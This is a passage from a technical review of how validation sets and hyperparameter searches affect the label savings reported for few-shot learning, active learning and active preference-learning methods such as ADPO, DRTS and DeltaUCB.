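Developers can also try to do without validation labels by getting more out of the training labels. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, by Perez, Kiela and Cho, tested two standard ways to do this. In cross-validation, the developer divides the training labels into $K$ parts, or folds, trains on all but one, measures the loss on the fold left out, and repeats this for every fold. The minimum description length method instead goes through the folds in order, predicting each from those before it:

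$$\text{CV}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(F_k \mid \text{all other folds}), \qquad \text{MDL}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(F_k \mid F_1,\dots,F_{k-1})$$

Here $L(F_k \mid S)$ is the loss on fold $k$ of a model trained on $S$. With five labels and one per fold, cross-validation predicts each label from the other four. The minimum description length method predicts the second from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. Its name comes from data compression, where a model that predicts the next label well could be used to store the whole list in less space. Both methods use every label for training and for validation, so neither adds to the full label count.

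The researchers used them to choose prompts for nine language models, the largest being the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The models had to complete facts such as a person's birthplace after seeing five examples, and each of the 41 kinds of fact had about 12 candidate prompts. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most of the models, cross-validation beat a random choice only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples instead of five did not consistently improve the results.

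Hyperparameters were no easier to choose. The few-shot method ADAPET had 32 training labels per task and 16 possible combinations of two settings. Across eight language tasks, the best combinations averaged 77.2 and a random choice averaged 73.9, while choosing by minimum description length averaged 73.4 and by cross-validation 73.0. The 77.2 is somewhat inflated, because the best combinations were picked and scored on the same held-out examples. But that can't explain why both selection methods did slightly worse than random choice.

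A preliminary experiment suggested that cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 examples to choose better-than-average settings on two of the tasks, and that even 9,000 weren't enough on a third. The earlier calculation, in which 100 validation labels are enough to choose between two models with an average loss of under a point, assumes that the developer keeps the model that scored best. After cross-validation, the developer instead trains a new model with the winning settings, and fine-tuning varies so much from run to run that the new model may be worse. Perez and colleagues suggest that with more data it may be better to hold out one validation set and keep the winning model.

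They recommend counting validation examples as part of a few-shot method's data. They also recommend comparing methods tuned on a large validation set with ordinary supervised learning on the same total number of examples, which is equivalent to the equal-label baseline.

### Combining prompts instead of choosing one

Schick and Schütze replied that a developer doesn't need to find the best prompt. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a separate model with each of several prompts for the same task. Together, the models then label a set of unlabeled examples, and a final classifier trains on those pseudo-labels, with no confidence threshold to tune.

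They tested this with 10 or 100 training labels on three datasets of news, reviews and questions, and wrote 23 prompts for each. PET consistently beat even the best single prompt, which a developer couldn't have identified. Four prompts did nearly as well as 23. Adding prompts made of random words hardly changed the result, even when they outnumbered the good ones. Among the other settings, the learning rate mattered most, but the two values researchers commonly use worked best on all three datasets.

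Schick and Schütze then applied PET to RAFT, the benchmark with 50 labels per task and no public test labels. It averaged 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-experts. To detect failed training runs without extra labels, they checked whether a model got less than half of its training examples right or gave the same answer to everything. On one task, this check showed that the model needed twice as many training steps.

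The reply is convincing about prompts, and more so because RAFT gave the researchers no opportunity to tune on the test labels. But Schick and Schütze used the three labeled datasets to configure PET, working out how to write the prompts, how many to use and which settings to keep.

In 2021, a small change in a prompt's wording could make GPT-3 fail. Only a year later, T-Few passed the human score on RAFT with settings fixed in advance. People now give models instructions in ordinary language and rarely have to search through a dozen phrasings. Choosing a prompt or settings with only a handful of labels is still difficult, because the sample is so small.

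*LAMP* (2026) describes a way to adapt a pretrained model using four labeled images per class. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, the method improved accuracy by 5.3 to 6.7 points over a simpler baseline when the researchers chose its settings on the full validation set. That set has 540 images per class, or 135 for every training image. With one validation image per class, the search for settings fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 trials. This fallback is safe, but a developer with so few labels would almost never get the improvement. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) rules out a validation set for the task and looks for another way to choose checkpoints.

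Developers could also combine models instead of choosing some thresholds. A developer unsure whether to pseudo-label preference pairs at 0.8 or 0.9 could train a reward model at each value and average their scores, which takes more computing time but no more labels. This wouldn't work as well for a query threshold in active learning, because each value selects different examples to label and the developer would have to buy labels for all of them.

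### Fixed defaults

The simplest way to do without validation labels is to use the same settings for every task. Zhu and colleagues note that several later studies of semi-supervised image classification do this, partly in response to the criticism from Oliver and colleagues. Finding these defaults originally required labels, but a new user needs none for tuning if the defaults suit the new data.

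A test on the same benchmark can't show whether the defaults transfer. If researchers tuned a threshold on CIFAR-10 years ago and a new paper reuses it on CIFAR-10 with no validation set, the new results still benefit from the old validation labels. Perez and colleagues advise against borrowing settings like this, and RAFT's hidden test labels make such borrowing difficult.

The medical imaging study is a better test. For one of their two sets of borrowed settings, Huang and colleagues used the values that each method's inventors had published for CIFAR-10, after checking that these reproduced the published CIFAR-10 results. The models with borrowed settings also trained on the validation labels, so the comparison also tests whether those labels are better used for training or for validation. Using them for validation usually gave better results.

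Different starting points may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Zhu and colleagues'. COSINE had no clean training labels, so moving the validation labels into training gave the model its first ones. The medical models already had hundreds, and on three of the four datasets the validation labels only doubled that number. Additional labels usually help less as the training set grows. The medical networks were also more sensitive to their settings than the fine-tuned language models, and some did very badly with borrowed settings. Giving up validation therefore makes more sense when training labels are very scarce and the defaults are known to be reliable.

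DPO's settings transfer less reliably, as Mahadik and colleagues found when they tried their best settings on a second preference dataset. Even a small validation set could reveal such a failure, but someone who trains on every label and trusts the default settings would have no warning of it.

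## Why active learning is hard to tune

Validation is harder in active learning because the queried labels are a biased sample and each query threshold tried requires different labels. The best settings may also change as the labeled set grows.

### Choosing a strategy in advance

Siddhant and Lipton (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, warn that an active learner can spend its whole labeling budget and still do worse than random sampling. They add that researchers often avoided this problem unrealistically, by tuning their networks on the fully labeled dataset before hiding the labels and starting the simulation.

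Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, measured how often a strategy chosen in advance helps. They trained a support vector machine (SVM) and two kinds of neural network, a CNN and an LSTM, on four text classification datasets: movie reviews, product reviews, TREC questions, and statements labeled subjective or objective. They tested three query strategies. One picked the examples with the least certain predictions. Another, query by committee, picked those on which ten models disagreed most. The third, BALD, which doesn't work with an SVM, ran one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and picked the examples on which its answers varied most. Every run started from a random 2.5% of the pool, and the researchers averaged the results of ten runs.

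With labeled sets of 10% and 20% of the pool, at least one strategy beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and labeled-set size. Individual strategies beat it in only 60.9% of cases. A paper that highlights the best strategy for each dataset reflects the higher figure, which overstates how often a developer who has to commit to one strategy can expect to beat random sampling.

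Finding the best strategy by trial can use more labels than it saves. With 853 labeled movie reviews, the CNN's accuracy was 65.0% with random sampling and 65.5% with the best of the three strategies. Running all three to that size could take about 2,130 labels, because only the 213 starting labels are certain to be shared. Doubling the random sample to 1,706 labels raised accuracy to 69.4%. At that rate, about 100 more random labels would give the same half-point gain.

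A short trial may not be enough to choose a strategy, because Lowell and colleagues found that a strategy's early success didn't reliably predict later success.

Active learning did better at finding names in text, where it consistently beat random sampling. On OntoNotes, with 10% of the pool labeled, the simpler of two models scored 75.5 with uncertainty-based selection and 73.8 with random sampling.

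Siddhant and Lipton had more encouraging results. Active learning beat random sampling in all their experiments, including those on the same movie reviews and questions. When finding names, their models reached 98% to 99% of their full-data performance with 20% of the labels, while random sampling needed 50% for a comparable score. It is unclear why the two studies disagree, since they share an author and have similar designs. Lowell and colleagues traced much of an early discrepancy to their choice of pretrained word vectors, which few developers would think to tune. They also averaged ten runs instead of three, which makes their small differences more trustworthy.

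### Labels selected for a different model

Examples selected for labeling with one model may not suit another. Lowell and colleagues trained text classifiers on examples that a different kind of model had selected, and these classifiers beat those trained on random samples in only 37.5% of cases. On product reviews, with 20% of the pool labeled, the CNN reached 74.1% accuracy with a random sample, 74.9% with examples selected by a committee of CNNs, and only 65.2% with examples selected by a committee of LSTMs. Examples selected for named-entity recognition transferred much better and usually still beat a random sample.

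This limits how much a developer can save by caching labels. If a rejected trial used a different model, its labels may be less useful than labels for the same number of randomly chosen examples. None of these models was a large pretrained language model, so the effect could be smaller today.

### A validation set full of hard cases

A developer can set aside some of the queried labels for validation, but these may favor the wrong setting. In an invented example, 20% of the preference pairs in a pool are hard and the rest are easy. A reward model trained with setting A ranks 95% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones correctly, compared with 90% and 70% for setting B. Setting A is therefore more accurate on the whole pool, at 88% to B's 86%. But the query strategy selects uncertain pairs, so 80% of the queried labels are for hard ones. On validation labels with that mix, B scores 74%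 and A only 67%.

| Validation labels | Share of hard pairs | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | 20% | 88% | 86% |
| Random sample of the queried labels | 80% | 67% | 74% |

Setting A is two points better on the pool but looks seven points worse on the queried labels. The ranking flips when more than a third of the validation pairs are hard. Buying more labels with the same strategy doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

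Comparing query thresholds this way is even less reliable, because each run produces its own validation set. A run that queries only the most uncertain pairs gets the hardest set, so its model may look worst even if it is the best.

The starting labels are an exception, since developers usually draw them at random. Siddhant and Lipton chose their hyperparameters using only this starting sample, which was 2% of each dataset. For movie reviews, that was roughly 200 examples, enough mainly to rule out bad settings. They then kept the same settings until they had labeled half of each dataset, 25 times as much data.

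### Three ways around the validation paradox

*ActiveGLAE* (Rauch, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of ten text classification tasks, describes the "validation paradox" as a conflict between having a validation set and trying to reduce labeling. The term comes from Lüth and colleagues, who had used it for the cost of trying out rival strategies. In the full label count, the validation set falls under $V$ and trying out strategies falls under $D$, so a developer can solve one problem without solving the other.

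Rauch and colleagues found three approaches to validation sets in earlier studies of language models. Some researchers assume that all or part of a validation set already exists. Others take one from the labeled pool, which introduces the bias described above unless they use only randomly chosen labels. The rest use no validation set and fix the settings in advance.

Lüth and colleagues used a separate validation set and reported its size. They ran image classification experiments on five datasets, each with a small, medium and large labeling budget, and aimed for a validation set five times the size of the starting training set. In 12 of the 15 combinations of dataset and budget, the validation set was half the size of the final training set. The smallest CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, went from 50 training labels to 500 and had 250 validation labels throughout. They acknowledge that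 validation sets this large may be impractical, but cite Oliver and colleagues' finding that small ones are unreliable.

The 250 validation labels may have been worth collecting. With 200 training labels, their tuned network reached about 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random sampling. The same type of network needed 1,000 training labels to do as well in an earlier study by Bengar and colleagues, which doesn't mention tuning on a validation set. Even counting the validation labels, the tuned network used 450. The two teams' training procedures also differed in other ways, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

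The search also used few labels. For ordinary training, the researchers compared eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and image alteration, all on the same starting labels, so $D$ was zero. They didn't tune the query strategies, and they excluded any that needed a new hyperparameter, partly because the paradox makes such settings hard to choose. Their procedure can therefore be used to choose a learning rate but not a query threshold.

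Siddhant and Lipton scaled their validation data with the training set. On datasets that came with a validation set, such as the CoNLL 2003 news articles, when they had labeled 20% of the training pool, they used only 20% of the validation set for early stopping. They considered it unreasonable to assume that someone with 500 training examples would have 10,000 for validation.

Scaling also makes the full saving easy to work out. If validation labels are a fixed fraction $r$ of the training labels for both the method and the baseline, the fraction cancels:

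$$S_{\text{full}} = 1-\frac{n_m(1+r)}{n_b(1+r)} = 1-\frac{n_m}{n_b} = S_{\text{reported}}$$

If the validation set shrinks in proportion to the training set, reaching the same score with 20% of the labels instead of 50% is a 60% saving whether or not the count includes validation. This setup is about as close as a simulation gets to counting every label, although it assumes that the smaller validation set is still large enough for tuning.

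### Settings that change along the way

A setting that works for the starting labels may not work once more are added. Lüth and colleagues tuned once, at the start of each experiment. On MIO-TCD, a dataset of traffic images, the best learning rate in their search was 0.01 with 55 or 275 training labels and 0.1 with 1,100. On CIFAR-10, the same settings were best at all three sizes.

Their networks' accuracy also dipped at around 7,000 labels on MIO-TCD and on ISIC-2019, a dataset of skin lesions. Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raised balanced accuracy on ISIC-2019 from 52.6% to 55.6%. The paper describes the change as a remedy for both datasets, but in its own results the change lowered the MIO-TCD score from 64.3% to 62.9%. The evidence that developers need to retune therefore comes mainly from ISIC-2019, where the gain was about three points. Developers might never notice such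 a dip without a fixed validation set, which can also help them choose a new learning rate without any more labels.

Rauch and colleagues deliberately did without one and trained the language model BERT with fixed settings on all ten tasks, once with five epochs per round and once with 15. The table shows how many points of accuracy four strategies gained or lost compared with random sampling, averaged over the whole run and all tasks. Entropy picks the most uncertain examples, and CoreSet picks examples that cover the pool. CAL picks examples that the model treats differently from similar labeled ones. BADGE picks examples that are both uncertain and different from one another.

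| Strategy | 500 labels, 5 epochs | 500 labels, 15 epochs | 1,600 labels, 5 epochs | 1,600 labels, 15 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −0.83 | +0.26 | +0.23 | +0.61 |
| CoreSet | −0.89 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.74 |
| CAL | −1.15 | −0.08 | −0.28 | +0.80 |
| BADGE | +1.95 | +0.95 | +1.77 | +1.58 |

With 500 labels, CoreSet is worse than random sampling after five epochs and better after 15. The number of epochs mattered much more than the strategy. Training for 15 epochs instead of five improved random sampling by 8.0 points with 500 labels and 4.8 points with 1,600, so a developer who guessed five epochs would lose more points than even BADGE could recover.

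Still, these results give later users a default that needs no validation labels. Training for 15 epochs was better on average at both budgets, and BADGE was the best strategy in every column. Lüth and colleagues also found BADGE the most reliable strategy for images. Developers can also reduce the risk of choosing too few epochs by continuing to train the previous round's model instead of starting again from the original BERT. When Rauch and colleagues did this, most of the difference between five and 15 epochs disappeared.

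### 4.6 million combinations

Developers who can't compare strategies on their own data have to rely on published rankings. Gonsior and colleagues investigated why those rankings often contradict one another. They set up a grid of 4,636,800 combinations of 92 datasets, 28 query strategy implementations, six batch sizes, three model types, five train-test splits, and 20 starting sets per split. Running it took about 3.6 million processor hours.

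The strategies' rankings varied greatly between datasets. They also changed with very large batches and with some ways of condensing a whole run into one score. In the paper's own comparison, SVMs and random forests (collections of decision trees) gave quite different rankings, although its summary plays down the effect of model type. The choice of starting set or data split hardly affected the rankings once the researchers had averaged over everything else.

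Even the choice of software affected the results. The scores of two implementations of a strategy called QUIRE had a correlation of only 44.5%. Some of that disagreement is noise, since two implementations of random sampling had a correlation of just 78.5%.

Studies with fewer than about 2,000 randomly chosen combinations could easily produce a misleading ranking of strategies, while about 4,000 were usually enough to come close to the ranking from the full grid. Several of the earlier studies that Gonsior and colleagues list had only a few hundred combinations. A developer who picks a strategy because it ranked first in one small study is relying on weak evidence.

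On most datasets, however, the strategies were less than one point apart, so choosing the wrong one usually lowers accuracy only slightly. But only the strategies that select examples with a small margin between the two most likely classes beat random sampling overall. The grid contained no language models and mostly small datasets, so the strategy that did best in it may not be the best choice for preference data.

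### What practitioners report

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder et al., 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing, 63 of whom had used active learning. Among those who had tried other ways to cope with a shortage of labels but not active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected setup to take too much work, and 32% lacked suitable tools or didn't know of any. Only 12% said its effectiveness was hard to estimate in advance, the answer closest to the validation paradox. But people who haven't used a method may not know how hard it is to tune. Respondents who had used active learning named choosing a model and query strategy as their third-biggest difficulty, after hard labeling decisions and coordinating several annotators.

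The survey also covered 33 projects since 2020 in which people labeled the data. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful, but said that active learning had been effective in only 67%. They would use it again in 28 of the 33. These figures may be too favorable, because the researchers had emailed invitations to 601 people who had published papers on active learning. Respondents were also reporting their impressions, and few probably had a random sample of equal size for comparison.

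### Whether every project needs a validation set

Siddhant and Lipton justified scaling their validation set by assuming that anyone with a larger budget would collect more labels for both training and validation. This suggests defending active learning on the grounds that any responsible project needs a fixed, random validation set, so its labels aren't a cost of active learning in particular.

The defense is largely right about $V$, because validation labels that both approaches need don't change the number of labels saved. About 30% of the projects in the survey had a held-out set with trusted labels and tested the model on it to decide when to stop labeling. The others may have had one too, but the survey covered only how they decided to stop.

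But unlike active learning, random sampling produces representative training labels, so a developer can set some aside to compare settings and then retrain on all of them, with no separate validation set. This works better with thousands of labels than with a few dozen, for which cross-validation was little better than guessing. Lüth and colleagues suggest adapting cross-validation to active learning but leave open how to do it. Active testing can make a separate validation set smaller, but it still requires extra labels.

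This difference can matter a lot when active learning saves few labels. On the movie reviews, the best strategy saved about 100 labels compared with random sampling, so a separate validation set of 100 labels would cancel the benefit if random sampling didn't need one.

The defense also doesn't cover $D$. A fixed validation set can measure the reward model produced with a query threshold of 0.70, but not the one that 0.60 would have produced. The developer could rerun the process at 0.60 using the labels already bought, since they would probably include most of the pairs it requests. But the developer has already paid for the labels that the lower threshold would have saved, so only later projects can benefit.

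## Recounting the savings of active preference learning

Active DPO (ADPO) is a good method to recount because its query threshold determines how many labels a run uses, and Ji and colleagues, who developed it, published results for several thresholds. They posted the first version of their paper in 2024 and published a revised version, which reports quite different savings, in a journal in September 2025. The machine learning conference ICML also lists the paper for 2026.

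### How ADPO decides which labels to buy

ADPO works through a fixed set of response pairs in batches of 64. For each pair, it computes the gap between the rewards that the model in training gives the two responses:

$$C = |h(y_1) - h(y_2)|$$

Here $h$ is the reward from the DPO loss. A small gap $C$ means the model barely favors either response. ADPO requests a label if $C$ is at most a threshold $\Gamma$, so a higher $\Gamma$ means more labels. If $C$ is above $\Gamma$, ADPO uses the response the model favors as a pseudo-label for training. With $\Gamma$ at 1.5, ADPO requests a label unless the model gives one response more than an 82% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula.

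The 2024 version prints this rule backwards. Under its equation 6.2, ADPO requests a label when the gap is at or above $\Gamma$, which would use the labeling budget on the pairs the model is surest about. The surrounding text describes the opposite, and in the experiments a higher $\Gamma$ led to more queries, which fits only the rule described above. The error probably comes from the theoretical algorithm behind ADPO, which applies its threshold to uncertainty and so does request a label when the value is high. Ji and colleagues corrected the equation in 2025.

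The theory also shows why the threshold needs tuning. Ji and colleagues prove a limit of order $d^2/\Delta^2$ on the number of labels their theoretical algorithm uses, however many prompts arrive. Here $d$ is the number of features in a linear reward, and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in reward between a best response and a worse one. The proof requires a threshold proportional to $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, but nobody knows $\Delta$ before collecting labels. A developer who guesses half the true value roughly quadruples the limit. Ji and colleagues suggest setting $\Delta$ by grid search, but their limit covers only one run of the algorithm, not the whole search. They also note that the theory doesn't directly apply to ADPO.

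### Half the labels for the same score

For the 2024 experiments, Ji and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Zephyr and used its 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They scored each trained model on six public benchmarks. The table shows the average score and the scores on two of the six.

| Training | Labels | Average of six | GSM8K (math) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 57.29 | 27.90 | 40.36 |
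| ADPO, $\Gamma$ = 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 20.39 | 48.41 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma$ = 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.59 | 24.41 | 47.56 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma$ = 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 | 28.51 | 45.52 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma$ = 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 | 29.26 | 43.20 |
| DPO, checkpoint partway through | 35,700 | 58.60 | 30.17 | 41.41 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 | 29.72 | 41.88 |

The headline result, at a threshold of 1.5, beats DPO by 0.35 points with 32,000 labels instead of 62,000, a saving of 48%. Of the four thresholds, only 1.5 and 1.8 beat DPO.

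Suppose a developer with 62,000 unlabeled pairs tried all four thresholds, kept the best one, and cached every label. The total would be between 43,000 labels, the number in the largest run, and 62,000, the number of pairs in the dataset. The headline run used 32,000 of these, so $D$ is between 11,000 and 30,000, and the full saving is between 0 and 31%.

The total number of labels depends on how much the runs' requests overlap. If each run requested its labels independently at random, the four together would need about 58,000 labels, saving 7%. Real runs would probably overlap more, because every reward gap is zero at the start of DPO training and so every run requests nearly all of the earliest labels.

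This recount applies only if Ji and colleagues used the sweep to choose the threshold, which they don't say they did. They call the sweep an ablation, an experiment that varies one part of a method to see how much it matters. However, 1.5 was the best of the four values, and they write that they "also conduct a grid search" for the threshold of a variant without pseudo-labels. A developer who had guessed 1.8 would have beaten DPO and saved 31% without a search. A guess of 1.3 would have saved 61% but scored 0.07 points less than DPO.

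The scores came from public benchmarks, so $V$ is zero unless the developer has a specialized task.

### A baseline that needed fewer labels

The saving depends at least as much on the choice of baseline as on the search. Ji and colleagues also scored a checkpoint from partway through the DPO run, after 35,700 labels. It scored only 0.06 points below the finished model, so a developer could have saved 42% of the labels by stopping there.

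Compared with that checkpoint, the headline ADPO run used 10% fewer labels and scored 0.41 points higher. A search that added more than 3,700 labels would cancel the saving, and the four-threshold sweep adds at least 11,000. ADPO saves more labels at the 1.3 threshold, where it matched the checkpoint's score with a third fewer, but again only if the developer already knew to use 1.3.

The variant without pseudo-labels discards confident pairs instead of training on them, so it isolates the effect of choosing which pairs to label. With 38,000 to 43,000 labels, it averaged 58.44 to 58.50, slightly below the DPO checkpoint, which had used fewer labels. Any advantage ADPO has therefore seems to come from the pseudo-labels.

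All of these differences are small. Ji and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between repeated runs, but Melikidze and colleagues repeated DPO training on UltraFeedback five times and found a standard deviation of about 0.3 points in the average of four benchmarks. So ADPO's lead of 0.35 points over DPO could easily be luck. But on the math benchmark GSM8K, ADPO with the lowest threshold scored 7.5 points below the starting model, a drop far too large to be ordinary variation.

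### A larger saving in the 2025 version

In the revised paper, Ji and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA. With a threshold of 1.3, ADPO used 16,000 labels, a saving of 74%, and averaged 65.88 on three benchmarks, compared with 62.80 for DPO. More than three-quarters of that lead came from TruthfulQA. DPO scored slightly higher on two benchmarks judged by AI, with 7.41 against 7.20 on MT-Bench and 13.57% against 12.67% on AlpacaEval 2.0. With a second model and a dataset of 6,751 pairs, ADPO used a threshold of 1.5, saved 46% of the labels and beat DPO on average. In the ICML abstract, Ji and colleagues still say that ADPO uses about half the queries.

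The three benchmarks do not include GSM8K. When Ji and colleagues rescored the four LoRA runs on these three, every threshold beat DPO, and the best was 1.0 instead of 1.5. (They list the DPO run in that comparison with 35,700 labels, but its scores are those of the 62,000-label run.) A developer relying on these benchmarks would have chosen the run with the fewest labels, whose model had become much worse at math.

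The revised paper also has a wider sweep of eight thresholds from 0.2 to 4.0. Each run used between 3,200 and 58,000 labels, so a developer who repeated the whole sweep would save at most 6%. But the results suggest that nobody needs to repeat it, because ADPO roughly matched or beat DPO on the three benchmarks over a wide range of thresholds, even with only about 6,000 labels. If almost any threshold works, a developer can pick one without a search, and tuning adds almost no labels. The sweep is good evidence for ADPO on those benchmarks, although the LoRA results suggest that math needs a higher threshold.

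Ji and colleagues now say that a developer can choose the threshold by grid search on "a small portion of the dataset". They don't give the size of that portion or say whether they chose their threshold of 1.3 this way. If the developer labeled 5% of the pairs for the search, the full count would be at most 19,100 labels and the saving would still be 69%.

A portion that small might not reveal much, because reward gaps take time to grow. In the run with the 1.3 threshold, ADPO assigned pseudo-labels to only 24 of the 3,200 pairs in its first 50 steps. With any higher threshold, it would have requested nearly the same labels up to that point. A separate short run would raise its learning rate sooner and might show a difference earlier.

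By the end of that run, ADPO had trained on 43,904 pseudo-labels, of which 76% matched the dataset's labels. The model had given each pseudo-label a probability of at least 79%, so it was overconfident. A developer would notice this only after buying labels for some of the pseudo-labeled pairs.

### One-sixth of the data

Melikidze and colleagues report that models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by their ActiveUltraFeedback pipeline beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs, a saving of at least 83%. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs, or 33% fewer, to match those trained on a full dataset collected without active selection.

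The two new selection rules look for pairs with a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the upper bound on one response's reward and the lower bound on the other's. DRTS draws a random value within each response's bounds and picks the response with the highest value, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. The table shows how much each approach improved the starting model, in percentage points, when it used every prompt.

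| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS (two likely winners) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB (a strong response and its closest rival) | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
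| DeltaQwen (large model over small one) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The researchers tried 12 combinations of three settings for each of the five active methods: the width of the reward bounds, how quickly one form of regularization fades, and how much past data each update uses. They chose the best combination separately for DPO and reward models, using the same benchmarks on which they report results. The random baseline has none of these settings.

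The search needed no new labels because an AI judge had already scored all 30 responses to every prompt, about 1.8 million in total. A developer who paid people to label would need 120,000 labels for 12 trials of 10,000 each if the trials shared none, twice the baseline's 60,000. The saving would disappear if each of the 11 rejected trials needed more than about 4,500 labels of its own, beyond the chosen trial's 10,000.

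A later user might not need to repeat the search. Melikidze and colleagues tested the methods on three other collections of prompts, and they list only one set of chosen settings for each method and purpose. DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random pairs by 4.7 to 6.8 points after DPO on all three. If they reused their settings unchanged, these results are good evidence that the settings transfer, at least between collections of general prompts.

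The search probably inflated the headline scores. Over five repeated runs, DRTS gained an average of 11.4 points instead of 12.7, and DeltaUCB gained 10.1 instead of 12.0. The standard deviation between runs was 0.6, so picking the best of 12 equally good settings would add about one point by chance. Even the lower figures are more than twice the gain from random pairs, so luck can't explain the advantage.

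Some of the advantage depends on labels from elsewhere. The pipeline estimates rewards using features from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which was already trained on a large collection of preference data. Anyone building a general assistant can download that model for free. But Melikidze and colleagues also hope to help in expert fields where labels are scarce, and the model's features may be a poor guide to which responses are good in those fields.

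DeltaQwen needs no preference labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and assumes the larger model's response is better. After DPO, DeltaQwen gained a point more than DRTS, so the active method saved no labels compared with DeltaQwen in that setting. DeltaQwen did much worse than DRTS at training reward models, and also fell behind it with two other preference-training methods, IPO and SimPO.

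With SimPO, random pairs gained 16.6 points and DRTS gained 18.1, so the choice of pairs mattered much less than with DPO. But random selection needed a large dataset to gain that much, while DRTS got close to its best score with far fewer pairs.

### Disagreement about which pairs to label

Choosing a selection rule is also a form of tuning, and researchers disagree about which pairs are most useful to label. ADPO selects pairs with small reward gaps, while DRTS and DeltaUCB select pairs with large ones. In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) recommend combining moderate gaps with broad coverage of response types.

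They base their selection on Fisher information, which measures how much a label is likely to improve the estimate of a model's parameters. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one label is

$$p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins and $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.05 when one response has a 95% chance of winning, so predictable labels teach the model little. But doubling the difference in features quadruples the information, and responses with very different features often have very different rewards. The best pairs are therefore usually somewhere in between, and the formula finds them without a threshold on the gap.

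Shen and colleagues report that their method works well across several language models and datasets. They also find that they get more from the same number of labels if some comparisons are between responses to different prompts, but this may make each label more expensive. Ji and colleagues, discussing another method, argue that typical users often cannot make such comparisons. Counting labels would miss that cost, since every label counts the same however hard it is to provide.

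Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labeling near-ties. Their goal is to predict the winner of every pair correctly, so they care about whether the model knows which response is better, and not by how much. If the model estimates a reward gap as somewhere between 0.4 and 1.6, the range is wide but the winner is clear. If the range is −0.1 to 0.3, the estimate is more precise, but either response could be better, so that pair needs the label more. Their ideal way of dividing the labels minimizes the worst value, over all pairs, of

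$$\frac{\text{uncertainty about the reward gap}}{\text{size of the true reward gap}}$$

The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate a range for each one as labels arrive. It could then keep labeling a pair until the range no longer includes zero, instead of relying on a tuned threshold. However, the published formula that Zhao and Jun use for the range is very conservative. With a Bradley-Terry reward based on ten features, its conditions can't hold until the learner has more than 45,000 labels, and with 100 features, more than 4.5 million. Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy method based on a heuristic, and report that their algorithms need fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic data.

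These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the methods address different problems. ADPO starts with existing pairs and still trains on the large-gap ones, using pseudo-labels. DRTS and DeltaUCB choose which two responses to pair, and a clear difference between the responses makes a good training example for DPO even if the label is easy to predict. A developer still has to know which situation applies, because three of the five active methods that Melikidze and colleagues tuned did worse than random pairs after DPO.

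### No gain over random pairs

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model writes new candidate responses throughout training and an AI judge labels some of the pairs. They compared random selection with a version of active preference learning (APL), a 2024 method by William Muldrew and colleagues, using the same number of labels for each. APL first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest reward gaps.

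Oh and colleagues ran experiments on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, and how much the trained model's accuracy changed on standard benchmarks. They used six judges, including three versions of GPT-5, and averaged each result over three runs.

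Random selection had a higher win rate than APL in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and judge, and a lower one in the other 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With the GPT-5 judges on UltraFeedback, random selection was always ahead by 4 to 7 points. APL's win rate there was 49% to 52%, so these judges rated its models about as good as the starting model.

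APL did prevent some serious failures, but not reliably. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with two of the weaker judges, random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 10 points with one and 12 with the other, though some runs collapsed completely and others did fine. With APL, accuracy hardly changed. On UltraFeedback, however, APL lost an average of 9 points in one combination where random selection lost nothing, and in two others both approaches lost more than 9. In total, average losses exceeded 9 points in six combinations with random selection and three with APL.

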